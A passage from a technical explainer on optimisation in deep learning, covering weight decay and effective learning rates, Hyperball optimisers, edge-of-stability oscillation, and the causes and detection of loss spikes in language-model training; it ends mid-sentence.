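$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}, \qquad \alpha_A = \frac{\|AX\|}{\|A\|\,\|X\|}$$

Each $\alpha$ measures how closely a matrix lines up with the inputs. Random initial weights hardly line up with them, so $\alpha_W$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ input features. The first updates line up closely, because the gradient is a combination of the inputs. The ratio of the updates' alignment to the weights' alignment therefore starts out proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. A network 16 times as wide needs relative updates a quarter as large, and dividing Adam's learning rate by 16 achieves this.

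Kosson and colleagues measured the alignments in LLaMA-style language models and found that this reasoning holds only briefly, because the ratio soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide models. For most of training, the models therefore needed the same relative update at either width. At equilibrium the relative update is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ stays the same while $\eta$ falls by a factor of 16, the wide model's relative updates are four times too small. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 16 corrects this. In models with up to a billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, the best learning rate transferred well with the adjusted decay and poorly without it.

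The alignment ratio falls partly because the batches are so large. Each update combines an input's own contribution with those of every other token in the batch. With $d$ input features, each of the other contributions aligns with that input only by chance, by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. But in a batch of $B$ tokens, these random contributions add up to about $\sqrt{B/d}$ times the input's own. Kosson and colleagues used about a million tokens per batch and at most 6,144 input features, so this factor was at least 13. Early in training, gradients from different tokens are strongly correlated and the updates still align well with the inputs. As the correlation weakens, the alignment comes to depend on width.

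If wide models need the same relative updates for most of training, it is not obvious why dividing the learning rate by the width helps at all. Kosson and colleagues argue that it acts as an extra warmup. A run with $\eta/m$ and $m\lambda$ starts with relative updates $m$ times smaller than a run with $\eta$ and $\lambda$, but reaches the same equilibrium. In a simple model with a constant learning rate, the ratio between them is

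$$s_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(m^2-1)(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}}}$$

With $m = 16$ and $\eta\lambda = 0.0004$, the formula predicts that the ratio starts at 1/16 and reaches 1/2 after about 5,600 steps. A run of 20 billion tokens takes about 19,000 steps at this batch size. The measured ratio grew faster than predicted, probably because gradients from nearby steps point in similar directions.

This explanation led to a new prediction that an explicit warmup could replace muP's division of the learning rate. The prediction was only partly successful. A linear warmup over half the run did not work. An extra factor that grew exponentially from $1/m$ to 1 gave good transfer, but it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. The explanation of why $\lambda$ must grow with width came after other groups had found that increasing $\lambda$ with width works, but the alignment measurements support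 the explanation.

The results are less consistent for image recognition. ResNets trained on ImageNet did not need the extra warmup. In the wider ones, the lowest validation loss came with larger changes to the outputs than the lowest training loss did, so the best learning rate depended on which loss was being minimized. Keeping $\eta\lambda$ constant still gave much better transfer than leaving $\lambda$ unchanged.

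### Fixing the weight norm

If weight decay is useful mainly because it controls the relative update, an optimiser could set the relative update directly. Hyperball, introduced in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, keeps every weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers at its initial norm $R$. It takes the update $u_t$ from another optimiser, changes its length to $\eta_t R$, and then restores the weights to their original length:

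$$\widetilde W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t R\,\frac{u_t}{\|u_t\|}, \qquad W_{t+1} = R\,\frac{\widetilde W_{t+1}}{\|\widetilde W_{t+1}\|}$$

If the weights are $(3, 4)$, the update is at right angles to them and $\eta = 0.01$, the first step gives $(3.04, 3.97)$ and the second restores the length to 5. The weights turn by 0.01 radians, and they would turn by the same angle if they started at $(30, 40)$. Hyperball needs no weight decay because the second step undoes any growth in the weights' length.

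AdamH is Hyperball combined with Adam, and MuonH is Hyperball combined with Muon. Muon is an optimiser that averages past gradients of a weight matrix and makes the average equally strong in every direction it contains. In models with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 per cent more tokens to reach MuonH's loss, and about 10 per cent more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. The 20 to 30 per cent therefore includes the benefit of switching from Adam to Muon, although the paper's abstract presents it as a gain over weight decay. MuonH's gain over Muon with weight decay is roughly 9 to 18 per cent.

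A larger experiment has the same problem. After 159 billion tokens, a MuonH model with 8 billion weights finished with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW model's, but the runs differed in both optimiser and norm constraint, and the researchers chose the settings by hand.

Results on a public benchmark for training a small GPT model are more mixed. AdamH reached the target loss in 4,875 steps, 13 per cent fewer than AdamW. Fixing the norm saved no steps with Muon. MuonH and Muon with weight decay both took 3,325 steps and finished with losses of 3.2782 and 3.2790, respectively.

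The evidence on learning-rate transfer is stronger. In models with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, 3 with AdamW and 4 with Muon and weight decay. The tested rates were a factor of $\sqrt 2$ apart, so 1.4 is a single step in the search. The best rate also varied by a factor of only about 1.4 when the width grew from 128 to 2,048. This is expected if the relative update is what needs to stay the same.

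### How much of the gain comes from the schedule

MuonH usually learns more slowly than Muon with weight decay at first and overtakes it later. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, asked whether its updates point in better directions or whether the weights simply turn at different speeds. They calculated the angular update from

$$\tan\angle(W_t, W_{t+1}) = \frac{\eta_t\|u_t\|\sqrt{1-c_t^2}}{(1-\eta_t\lambda)\|W_t\| - \eta_t c_t\|u_t\|}$$

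where $c_t$ is the cosine between the weights and $u_t$. They defined the effective learning rate as this angle divided by $\|u_t\|$, recorded it at every step of one run, and adjusted the learning rate of the other optimiser to match.

This largely turned MuonH's loss curve into that of Muon with weight decay, and vice versa. Xiao and colleagues also found that the part of the update along the weights had little direct effect on how far the weights turned. The optimisers therefore differed mainly in their effective learning rate schedules. At a constant nominal learning rate, the effective rate of Muon with weight decay fell quickly as the weights grew, while MuonH's stayed almost constant after a short initial phase.

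They then tried to speed up MuonH with a steeper schedule. MuonH learned faster early on, but ordinary Muon could overtake it later. Fixing the norm does not remove the need to tune the schedule, at least in the dense language models and Muon variants they tested.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, showed that the decay of the effective learning rate can affect comparisons between optimisers. They trained with Muon and MuonH, tuning each peak learning rate separately and ending both schedules at 10 per cent of the peak. Both optimisers reached a validation loss of 3.238. But Muon's effective learning rate had fallen to 4.7 per cent of its peak on average, while MuonH's had fallen only to 10 per cent. When they let MuonH's rate fall to 4.7 per cent too and retuned its peak, its loss improved to 3.221. MuonH had a fixed weight norm both times, so the improvement came from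 the schedule.

Yuan and colleagues also derived formulas for converting learning rates between Muon and MuonH. Muon with the converted MuonH schedule also reached 3.221. MuonH with a converted Muon schedule matched Muon's final loss to within 0.000005 when the schedules ended at zero.

This close match checks the algebra and the code, but it does not show that the learning rate alone was responsible. The method for ordinary transformers also computes each gradient at weights rescaled to the target optimiser's length. Both optimisers then use the same gradients and turn the weights by the same angles, so they must follow the same path apart from rounding. Yuan and colleagues list *From LR to ELR* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) among three concurrent papers with closely related ideas.

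Liu and colleagues ran the strongest test. They trained language models with nominal learning rates that rose, fell or oscillated, and adjusted the weight norms so that $\eta/\|W\|$ was the same in every run. In a model with 124 million weights, runs with the same initial weights and data order had loss curves that differed from the reference run's by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average. Changing only the initial weights produced a difference of 0.011, and changing only the data order produced a difference of 0.016. In 26 comparisons, including different optimisers and models with up to a billion weights, the average difference was always below 0.005.

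They then let the norms vary freely and changed only the learning rate. A run without weight decay matched the loss curve of a run with $\lambda = 0.1$ to within 0.0048. The loss curve of Muon with weight decay matched that of MuonH to within 0.0012, excluding the first 7,500 steps, when the curves briefly separated. This is good evidence that weight decay and Hyperball affect the training loss mainly through the effective learning rate.

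Scale invariance cannot be the whole explanation. Removing the normalisation of queries and keys raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Fixing the learned multipliers in the remaining normalisation layers raised it to 0.0184, even though this made the network closer to scale-invariant. The multipliers may adjust to changes in the length of the weights, but Liu and colleagues do not determine the mechanism. The match also worsened when the learning rate and weight norm oscillated quickly, with differences of 0.0028 for two cycles over the run and 0.0075 for 32.

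The effective learning rate also helped to predict the loss of new runs. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to four runs without Hyperball, then used it to predict the loss of two runs with Hyperball. The typical error was 0.021 with effective learning rates and 0.251 with nominal ones. This gap exaggerates the benefit, since a nominal learning rate means something different under Hyperball. On new runs without Hyperball, using effective rather than nominal learning rates reduced the error from 0.024 to 0.013.

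The formula explains why runs with weight decay can have a higher loss early in training but a lower loss at the end. A high effective learning rate speeds up learning but also adds noise, which hides some of the progress until the rate falls. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting with a weight norm like that of a run with $\lambda = 0.3$ and then making the norm grow faster late in training. The final loss was lower than with ordinary weight decay, so the benefit does not come from a small weight norm itself. AdamC also keeps the weight norm larger near the end of training, which makes it more likely that its lower loss came from the effective learning rate falling more steeply.

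Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss. Two runs with matching loss curves can have different weights, internal representations and performance on tests. Researchers can therefore use the effective learning rate to predict how quickly the loss will fall, but not to identify which mechanisms the network has formed.

### Growing weights and loss of plasticity

In Liu and colleagues' runs without weight decay, growing weights made the effective learning rate fall much faster than the schedule.

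According to the norm equations, the squared weight norm grows by about $\eta^2C$ per step under Adam with a constant learning rate and random gradients. Once this growth outweighs the initial norm, the weight norm is proportional to $\sqrt t$ and the relative update to $1/\sqrt t$. The relative update therefore shrinks tenfold between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000. Under SGD, the effective learning rate also falls as $1/\sqrt t$.

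A higher constant learning rate does not prevent this. Doubling $\eta$ doubles the updates, but it eventually doubles the weight norm too, so the relative update ends up the same. Kosson and colleagues think this is a main reason learning rates transfer fairly well between widths even without weight decay.

On a fixed dataset, the slowdown acts as an unplanned learning-rate schedule and can help. It is more of a problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, so its data change as its behaviour does. If an agent first reaches a new level of a game after a million steps, it has to learn that level with weights that change direction a tenth as fast as they did at step 10,000. Researchers call a declining ability to learn new things "loss of plasticity".

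The gradient norm falls as the weights grow, so the agent may seem to have converged on a good strategy. Recording each layer's weight norm or angular update would show that learning has slowed.

Even then, slow turning may not be why the agent has stopped improving. Some neurons may no longer respond to any input, or the agent may no longer encounter situations it could learn from. The matching experiments on language models cannot settle this, because they measured the loss on data that did not change with the model's behaviour. A direct test is to shorten the scale-invariant weights to their original length partway through training. This restores the effective learning rate without changing the agent's behaviour at that moment. If the agent then learns the new level at its earlier speed, the length of the weights was slowing its learning.

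## Oscillation and loss spikes

The effective learning rate measures the size of a step given the length of the weights, but whether that step is too long also depends on how sharply the loss curves. If the loss curves too sharply, the step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands on the other side, higher than it started. The weights then oscillate, which raises the gradient norm and the parameter velocity without making net progress. Sometimes the oscillation grows until the loss spikes.

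### The stability limit

Consider one weight $x$ with loss $L = \tfrac12 hx^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hx$, so a step of plain gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,x_t$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and a curvature of 190, the factor is $-0.9$. Starting from 1, the weight moves to −0.9, 0.81 and −0.729, so it changes sign at every step but gets closer to the minimum. With a curvature of 210, the factor is $-1.1$. The weight moves to −1.1, 1.21 and −1.331, and after 50 steps it is 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start. The weight stops converging once the curvature reaches $2/\eta = 200$, where the factor is −1.

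At a curvature of exactly 200, a weight that starts at 0.01 jumps between 0.01 and −0.01 forever. The gradient norm is 2 and every update has length 0.02. After 1,000 steps the path length is 20 and the displacement is zero.

Momentum raises the limit to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, which is 380 for $\beta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$. Plain gradient descent with the same total step size would need $\eta = 0.1$, so its limit would be 20.

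In a network with many weights, the same calculation applies separately to each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, so its eigenvector is the first direction to become unstable.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks during training. They computed every gradient over the whole training set, so there was no gradient noise. One of their networks had two hidden layers and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the learning rate was low enough to put the limit at 600, the network's sharpness rose for almost the whole run but never reached that limit.

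With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. At first the oscillation was too small to affect the loss, which kept falling. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then continued to fall over long periods, with short rises in between, although classical theory predicts that the run should diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. Earlier researchers had seen parts of it, including the weights bouncing between the walls of a valley in the loss.

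The sharpness at the edge depends on the learning rate. When the learning rate was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped only at the new limit. A rise in sharpness while the learning rate is falling can therefore come from the schedule alone.

Training below the limit is possible but slow. In one comparison, this took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 at a higher learning rate. When a larger image classifier was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the limit would have required a learning rate under 0.0009.

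Nobody has yet explained why sharpness tends to rise. It rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With minibatches it doesn't settle at $2/\eta$, although higher learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower. The precise limit of $2/\eta$ therefore applies only to full-batch training, as does most of the theory below.

### Self-stabilisation and the central flow

A loss with two weights is enough to show why the oscillation does not grow for ever:

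$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\,y\,(x^2 - 1)$$

The curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$, and the gradient is $\bigl(xy,\ \tfrac12(x^2-1)\bigr)$. While $x$ is close to zero, the second entry is about $-\tfrac12$, so with $\eta = 0.01$ each step raises $y$ by about 0.005. Once $y$ passes 200, $x$ oscillates with growing amplitude. When $|x|$ exceeds 1, the second entry becomes positive and $y$ starts to fall. Once $y$ drops below 200, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle begins again. The two effects balance when $y = 200$ and $x$ alternates between 1 and −1.

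This example is simplified from one in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026). The original includes a cubic term that makes the cycles die down over time, which is closer to what happens in real networks.

The same feedback, called self-stabilisation, works in general. Let $\bar w$ be the centre of the oscillation, $u$ the sharpest direction, $S$ the sharpness and $x$ the distance from the centre. A Taylor expansion gives the gradient at the weights themselves:

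$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The middle term drives the oscillation and changes sign whenever $x$ does, so it averages to zero. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and following it downhill lowers the sharpness. This term grows with the square of the oscillation's amplitude, which is why the sharpness often drops suddenly after a long climb.

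Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this expansion to predict the average path of the weights. They call that path the central flow. With one oscillating direction, it follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

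where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillation. They chose the only value that holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$. In the two-weight example, $\nabla S$ is $(0, 1)$ and $-\nabla L$ at the centre is $(0, \tfrac12)$, so $\sigma^2 = 1$, which agrees with an $x$ that alternates between 1 and −1. Put differently, the central flow removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness and follows the rest.

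They tested it on several kinds of network. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the predicted weights stayed close to the real ones, while predictions that left out oscillation drifted away from them. The theory also predicted how large the oscillations would be, even with three directions oscillating at once. It became less accurate at high learning rates and after large spikes. Spikes caused more trouble with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

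Two papers from 2026 refine the theory. The central flow stops the sharpness as soon as it reaches the limit, whereas in a real run it first overshoots. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, follows the size of the oscillation as a separate quantity that obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(S - \frac{2}{\eta}\right)x$$

One gradient step lasts a time $\eta$ in this model. At a sharpness of 210 and a learning rate of 0.01, the oscillation therefore grows by a factor of $e^{0.1} = 1.105$ per step, close to the 1.1 calculated above. The overshoot occurs because the oscillation starts tiny and cannot push the sharpness down until it has grown. By then the sharpness is well above the limit, and the loss spikes. If the model starts with a larger oscillation, the sharpness is pushed down sooner.

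Berthier derives the central flow by explicitly assuming a steep valley with a gentle slope along its floor. If the floor is less steep than the walls by a factor $\varepsilon$, the motion has three timescales. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the weights cross the valley at every step, the cycles of self-stabilisation take on the order of 100 steps, and progress along the floor takes on the order of 10,000. Smoothing a log over ten steps would remove the crossings but leave the cycles, which could easily be mistaken for separate events in training. Berthier presents his results as well-supported conjectures, and he has to assume that the average path stays within the stability limit.

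### How oscillation appears in the logs

When the two-weight example is in balance, the gradient norm is 200 at the weights and 0.5 at the centre of the oscillation, where $x = 0$. Each update has length 2, but the next update cancels almost all of it. The logged gradient norm and parameter velocity are both large, even though the weights return to nearly the same place every second step.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in the vision transformer. The squared gradient norm was much smaller along the central flow than at the actual weights, because most of the gradient pointed across the valley.

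Now suppose we halve the learning rate when $x = 1$ and $y = 200$. The next step lands exactly at $x = 0$, the loss drops from 0 to −100, and the gradient norm drops from 200 to 0.5. The centre of the oscillation has not moved, although on a plot the change would look like a sudden discovery. A drop in the loss just after a cut in the learning rate is therefore poor evidence of a new mechanism.

Minibatch training adds random movement to the oscillation. Lan and colleagues found that a typical weight in a ResNet reversed direction every 6.7 steps, which either the noise or the oscillation could explain. The norm of the gradient or of the update can't distinguish the two, since both increase it. Repeating the measurement with a much larger batch would help, because that reduces the noise but not the oscillation caused by excessive curvature.

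### Detecting a loss spike

The training loss always fluctuates, so researchers need a rule for deciding when a rise counts as a spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six open language models from the developers of K2-V2, uses a robust z-score. It compares the current loss $y_t$ with the median $m_t$ of the recent losses:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}_t = \operatorname{median}_{s}\,|y_s - m_s|$$

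The recent window covers 1 per cent of the run. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a loss from the running median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. The median and MAD work better here than the mean and standard deviation because a few huge spikes barely change them.

A spike episode begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps. Normally distributed noise would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps. In the largest model, a single-step spike raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07, a z-score of about 15. One unit of $z$ was therefore about 0.012 in loss, and a rise to 0.95 would have been enough to start an episode. The same rise in loss has a higher z-score in a run with a smoother loss curve, so the score measures how unusual a rise is, not how much damage it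 does.

The largest model has 375 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Its developers trained it in two phases on different data. When a run went wrong, they restarted it from a checkpoint, so the log contains discarded branches as well as the path that led to the final model. They use the term "rollback" for a restart from any checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

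| Model | Steps | Spikes on the path to the final model | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
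| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

Counting spikes only along the path to the final model would miss 69 per cent of those in phase 1. On that path, half of the phase 1 spikes lasted four steps or fewer, but the largest had a z-score of about 950.

The models with 3.7 and 36 billion weights saw the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, batch size and weight decay. One had 225 spikes on its final path and the other had 30, so the data and these settings don't fully determine how often a model spikes. The two models differ in depth, use of experts and attention layer design, and the comparison doesn't identify which of these matters.

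The learning-rate schedule may affect when spikes occur. In the smallest model, whose learning rate fell along a cosine curve, 91 per cent of the spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the runs with a constant rate, between 43 and 67 per cent came that early. The developers suspect that the constant rate explains the difference. Their explanation is consistent with the stability limit, which rises as the learning rate falls, but the smallest model also differed from the others in size, batch size and training length.

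### The gradient norm before a spike

Weight decay can make the gradient norm drift upwards over many thousands of steps, so a useful warning of a spike would have to come from a faster change. *K2-Horizon* tests for such a warning by modelling the probability that a spike would begin at each step of the 375-billion-weight run, using the gradient norm in the steps before. The analysis also accounts for the number of recent spikes and the time since the run last spiked or restarted.

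An elevated gradient norm clearly predicted a spike only in the last ten steps before it. Over those steps, each standard deviation of elevation in the log gradient norm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in phase 1 and by 1.8 in phase 2. Elevation 11 to 100 steps beforehand did not measurably improve the prediction.

These ratios are of limited use for prediction because spikes are rare. On the path to the final model, a spike began at about one step in 2,500 during phase 1. An elevation of two standard deviations would multiply the odds by about 3.6, to roughly one step in 700, so nearly all alarms triggered at that level would be false.

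The developers also decline to call the rise an independent warning, since it comes so close to the spike that it may be part of it. The stability calculation suggests how an instability could grow for many steps before it becomes visible in the gradient norm. Suppose the norm is normally 1, and an oscillation adds a component at right angles to the usual gradient. This component grows by 10 per cent per step. A hundred steps before it reaches 0.45, it is about 0.00003, too small to see in the norm. At 0.45, it raises the norm by only 10 per cent. Twenty steps later, the component is 3 and the norm has more than tripled.

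*K2-Horizon* does not report sharpness, so oscillation is only a possible explanation for its spikes. A batch of unusual text could cause an equally short spike.

Ten steps would also be too late for the developers' safeguards. Their monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. They saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps.

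### How Adam can cause a spike

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, describe a cause that begins with gradients that are too small. As a weight's gradients shrink, so does $v$, Adam's running average of their squares. Adam divides the step by $\sqrt{v}$, so the weight becomes more sensitive to any new gradient. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and curvature $h$, a single weight is unstable when

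$$\frac{\eta h}{\sqrt{v}} > 2\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} = 38$$

They trained a single weight on $L = \tfrac12\theta^2$, where the curvature is always 1. For every learning rate they tried, the loss fell smoothly and then spiked when $\eta/\sqrt v$ reached about 38. Nothing about the shape of the loss had changed, so the optimiser alone caused the spike. They describe five stages:

1. The loss falls and the weights are stable.
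2. The gradients become small. The average $v$ falls as old gradients fade from it, and the step size $\eta/\sqrt v$ rises.
3. The step size passes the limit and the weight starts to oscillate. Its gradients grow, but they are still small compared with $\sqrt v$, so $v$ goes on falling. The step size rises further when it should be shrinking, and the loss spikes.
4. The gradients grow large enough to push $v$ up, which reduces the step size.
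5. The step size drops below the limit and the loss falls again.

The third stage follows from Adam's formula. The new average is $\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$, which exceeds $v$ only if $g^2$ does. A gradient that doubles from a hundredth of $\sqrt v$ to a fiftieth therefore has almost no effect on the average.

In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the weight became unstable at step 782, but $v$ did not begin to rise until step 845. During those 63 steps, $\sqrt v$ fell by about 0.5 per cent per step, which would take the step size to about 37 per cent above the stability limit. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v$ responded almost at once, and the weight oscillated without a large spike.

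For a network with many weights, the largest curvature after Adam's rescaling gives too many alarms, because the gradient may not point in that direction. Bai and colleagues instead measure the curvature along the gradient itself. By the second-order approximation from the discussion of gradient noise, with $H$ again the matrix of second derivatives, a noise-free step of plain gradient descent raises the loss when

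$$\frac{g^\top Hg}{\|g\|^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}$$

For Adam, they replace $H$ with a version that includes the division by $\sqrt v$ and the effect of momentum. In a small network that learned a sum of two sine waves, the largest rescaled curvature passed the limit at ten different steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the curvature along the gradient was also above the limit.

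They then trained a transformer with about 10 million weights on a synthetic reasoning task. This run also had seven spikes. Before each one, the average squared gradients of the embedding and of some attention weights were multiplied by 0.999003 per step. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, that is almost exactly the rate at which $v$ falls when new gradients contribute nothing. This result is the best evidence that the mechanism also operates in a transformer.

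Minibatch noise made the curvature along the gradient too erratic to use directly, so Bai and colleagues' predictor used the lowest value from the previous, current and next steps. It matched all seven spikes, but it is better at explaining spikes than forecasting them, because it needs the curvature at the next step and so can't give a warning at the current one.

In a separate run they trained a language model with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens. Before the spike they examined, the gradient norms of some layers became unusually small. This is consistent with the rise in K2-Horizon, because that rise was in the global norm, which can hide a fall in one layer. In the earlier example of twelve layers, with one gradient norm of 1 and eleven of 0.1, reducing one of the smaller norms to 0.01 would lower the global norm by less than half a per cent. Per-layer norms are therefore worth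 recording, and unusually low values deserve as much attention as high ones.

Lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes less frequent in the 187-million-weight model. In a small network, raising Adam's constant $\epsilon$ to 0.1 just before a spike removed it entirely. Decaying the learning rate is less dependable. Bai and colleagues proved that, in their one-weight example, common decay schedules cannot guarantee stability if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1.

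K2-Horizon's developers used $\beta_2 = 0.95$, and their largest model still had hundreds of spikes. At that setting, $v$ averages squared gradients over about 20 steps, compared with 1,000 at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. It is therefore less likely to stay mismatched with the gradients for long, so some of those spikes probably had other causes. Bai and colleagues expect the shape of the loss and Adam's averages to act together in large models. They tracked most of their curvatures with full-batch gradients because noise obscures the timing.

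### Batches that trigger spikes

Unusual text can produce a large gradient without any prior instability. Deviations in the gradient normally cancel in an average over many tokens. A thousand independent deviations of length 1 have an average of length about 0.03. If the thousand tokens come from one repeated phrase, their deviations may be almost identical, and the length of the average stays near 1.

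Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, removed such text before training OLMo 2, a family of open language models. Their filter drops documents with repeated sequences of 32 or more n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens). They report that the filter reduced loss spikes. They also changed the normalisation layers, added normalisation to the queries and keys, penalised extreme output scores and stopped applying weight decay to the embeddings, so the filter alone can't account for the stability of the finished models.

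The 375-billion-weight K2-Horizon run shows that a batch can trigger a loss spike with one set of weights but not with another. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The spike returned after a rollback to step 199,500. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike.

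More spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run restarted more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 before an engineer went back to step 200,000. Going further back helped, which it should not have done if the batches alone had been responsible, so the weights or the optimiser's averages at the later checkpoint must have contributed.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, using small language models with deliberately high learning rates. Skipping the batches that triggered short spikes only postponed the spikes. Ignoring the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the models learned less well.

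A change in the architecture had a larger effect. Adding learned multipliers to the normalisation layers of a model with 162 million weights, with everything else unchanged, greatly reduced the short spikes across five pairs of runs. The triggering tokens matter, but these results suggest that they set off an instability already present in the network.

### Rounding errors

Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, in which a run looks normal for most of training and then its loss rises permanently. They traced it to the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The gradients for their scores are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Because these add up to zero, plain SGD leaves the average score unchanged. Adam rescales each gradient separately, so its first step would raise the first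 score and lower the other two, all by the same amount. This lowers the average, which can drift a long way over many steps.

In exact arithmetic this drift would do no harm, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But computers round numbers. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, the only numbers available between 256 and 512 are even integers. Scores of 0.2 and 0.7 are distinct, but if both drift up by 300, they both round to 300, and the model gives the two tokens equal probability instead of favouring the second.

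To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights and changed only the precision of the output layer. Models that stored and computed the layer in BF16 failed first, and those that stored its weights in 32-bit numbers but computed in BF16 failed later. Models that used 32-bit numbers for both stayed stable in all five runs. The scores also grew in these stable models, so large scores were not enough to cause a failure.

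They also prevented the failures by training the output layer with SGD and momentum, penalising extreme scores, or subtracting the average output embedding after every step. All three kept the rounding error small. The precision test is unusually good evidence about cause because it changed one thing at a time. But the conditions were extreme, with a peak learning rate of 0.1, about 700 times that of the largest K2-Horizon model, and no weight decay to delay the failures. Nobody has shown that the same error causes spikes in large models at normal settings.

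For these slow failures, the rounding error is a more specific signal than the gradient norm. Measuring it requires recomputing the scores in 32-bit numbers and comparing them with the originals.

### Clipping and resetting the optimiser

Gradient clipping is the usual protection against spikes, but it did not prevent them in K2-Horizon, where a threshold of 1 clipped the gradient on about 1.5 per cent of steps in phase 1 and 0.5 per cent in phase 2. A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as gradients shrink. If the norm is normally 0.05, a gradient can reach twenty times its usual size before it is clipped, compared with twice its usual size if the norm is normally 0.5.

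A program could instead set the threshold from recent gradient norms, using a z-score like the one for the loss. This would catch a sudden large gradient from a bad batch, but it would be less suitable for the instability that Bai and colleagues describe. In that case, the gradients have to grow before $v$ can recover, so a strict limit on their growth would keep $v$ falling and prolong the instability, even though it would shorten the individual steps.

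Resetting momentum sets Adam's running average of gradients to zero, which immediately removes the contribution of a bad gradient. Without a reset, and with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient of 100 adds 10 to the average, and 3.5 of that remains ten steps later.

Resetting $v$ as well is risky because it can increase the step size for a weight that is already unstable. In the third stage of Adam's mechanism, a weight's gradient might be only a tenth of $\sqrt v$. A reset would restart $v$ from the current gradient, making the step size $\eta/\sqrt v$ ten times larger. Warming up the learning rate again reduces this risk.

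K2-Horizon's developers discarded all of the optimiser's averages between the two phases and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The second phase had fewer spikes, but it also used different data, so the reset may not be the reason. The reset also gave no lasting protection, since 109 spikes followed it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, restoring the optimiser's earlier averages and skipping the triggering batch delayed the next spike by only a few steps.

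## Sudden learning in small networks

In some small networks, the loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The gradient norm can jump at the same moment, which might mean that the network has just learned something new. Small networks are good for testing this because researchers know what the trained network should look like inside, and in the simplest case they can derive the whole training run mathematically.

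### A product of two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and has to learn to return the input unchanged. It needs $ab = 1$, and for an input of 1 the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(1-ab)^2$$

Both weights start at 0.01. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, where one unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps. The weights then follow

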